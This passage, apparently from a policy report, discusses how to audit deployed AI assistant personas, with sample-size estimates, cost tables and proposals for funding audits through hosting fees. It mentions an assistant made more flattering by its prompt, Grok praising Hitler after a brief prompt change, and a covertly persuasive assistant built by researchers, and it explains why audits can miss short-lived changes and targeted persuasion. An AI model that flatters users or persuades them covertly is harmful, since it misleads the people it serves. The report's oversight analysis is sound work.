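The record would have to cover more than the base model's name. The label "Inkling", for example, wouldn't show that the model was trained on Kimi K2.5 data. A record of the weights also wouldn't show a change to the system prompt, which was enough on its own to change Grok.

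A provenance record also depends on honest entries. It can't show whether a persona flatters people, so someone has to talk to the persona to find out.

### Auditing the finished assistant

In an audit, testers use the assistant as customers would and score its answers. This tests the base model, tuning and prompt together, and it works even if the deployer runs the model on a private machine.

The cost depends on how common the problem is. To detect a difference $d$ between two assistants' rates of some behaviour, an auditor needs roughly

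$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

conversations with each, where $p$ is the average of the two rates. Conlon and Schwardmann's flattering prompt raised the share of arguments that supported the user from 62% to 77%. If an auditor scored one argument per conversation, detecting that difference would take about 150 conversations with each version.

Auditors need far more tests to check for rare failures. If an assistant gives no dangerous answers in $n$ conversations, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about $3/n$. Showing that fewer than one conversation in 1,000 goes wrong therefore takes about 3,000 conversations without a failure. The costs below assume that each conversation takes a person ten minutes at $20 an hour.

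| Audit | Conversations | Cost | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it more flattering than an ordinary assistant? | 300 | $1,000 | Effects that build up over weeks |
| Are dangerous answers rarer than one in 1,000? | 3,000 | $10,000 | Dangers in situations the testers didn't try |

Auditors can also miss brief changes. The instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's praise of Hitler were active for about 16 hours, so a single check at a random time that month would have had about a 2% chance of catching them. A public log of prompt changes would help more, if the deployer kept it honestly.

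Covert persuasion is harder to find. To catch an assistant like the one Velez and colleagues built, testers would need to express different opinions from different accounts and make a good guess about which subject to raise. The deployer could instead search its conversation logs, but an outside auditor would need access to users' private messages.

The $10,000 audit would cost a deployer with a million users one cent per user, but a deployer with 1,000 users would pay $10 per user, probably more than the persona earns from each of them in a month. Deployers who choose their own auditors also have a reason to pick lenient ones.

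Hosts could spread the cost of audits among deployers. If 100 deployers each spent $940 a month on a GPU, a 1% fee would raise about $11,000 a year, enough for eleven of the smaller audits. Hosts could audit the most popular personas and a few others chosen at random. But hosts earn money from the personas they would be checking, so journalists, researchers and regulators would still need to run some audits.
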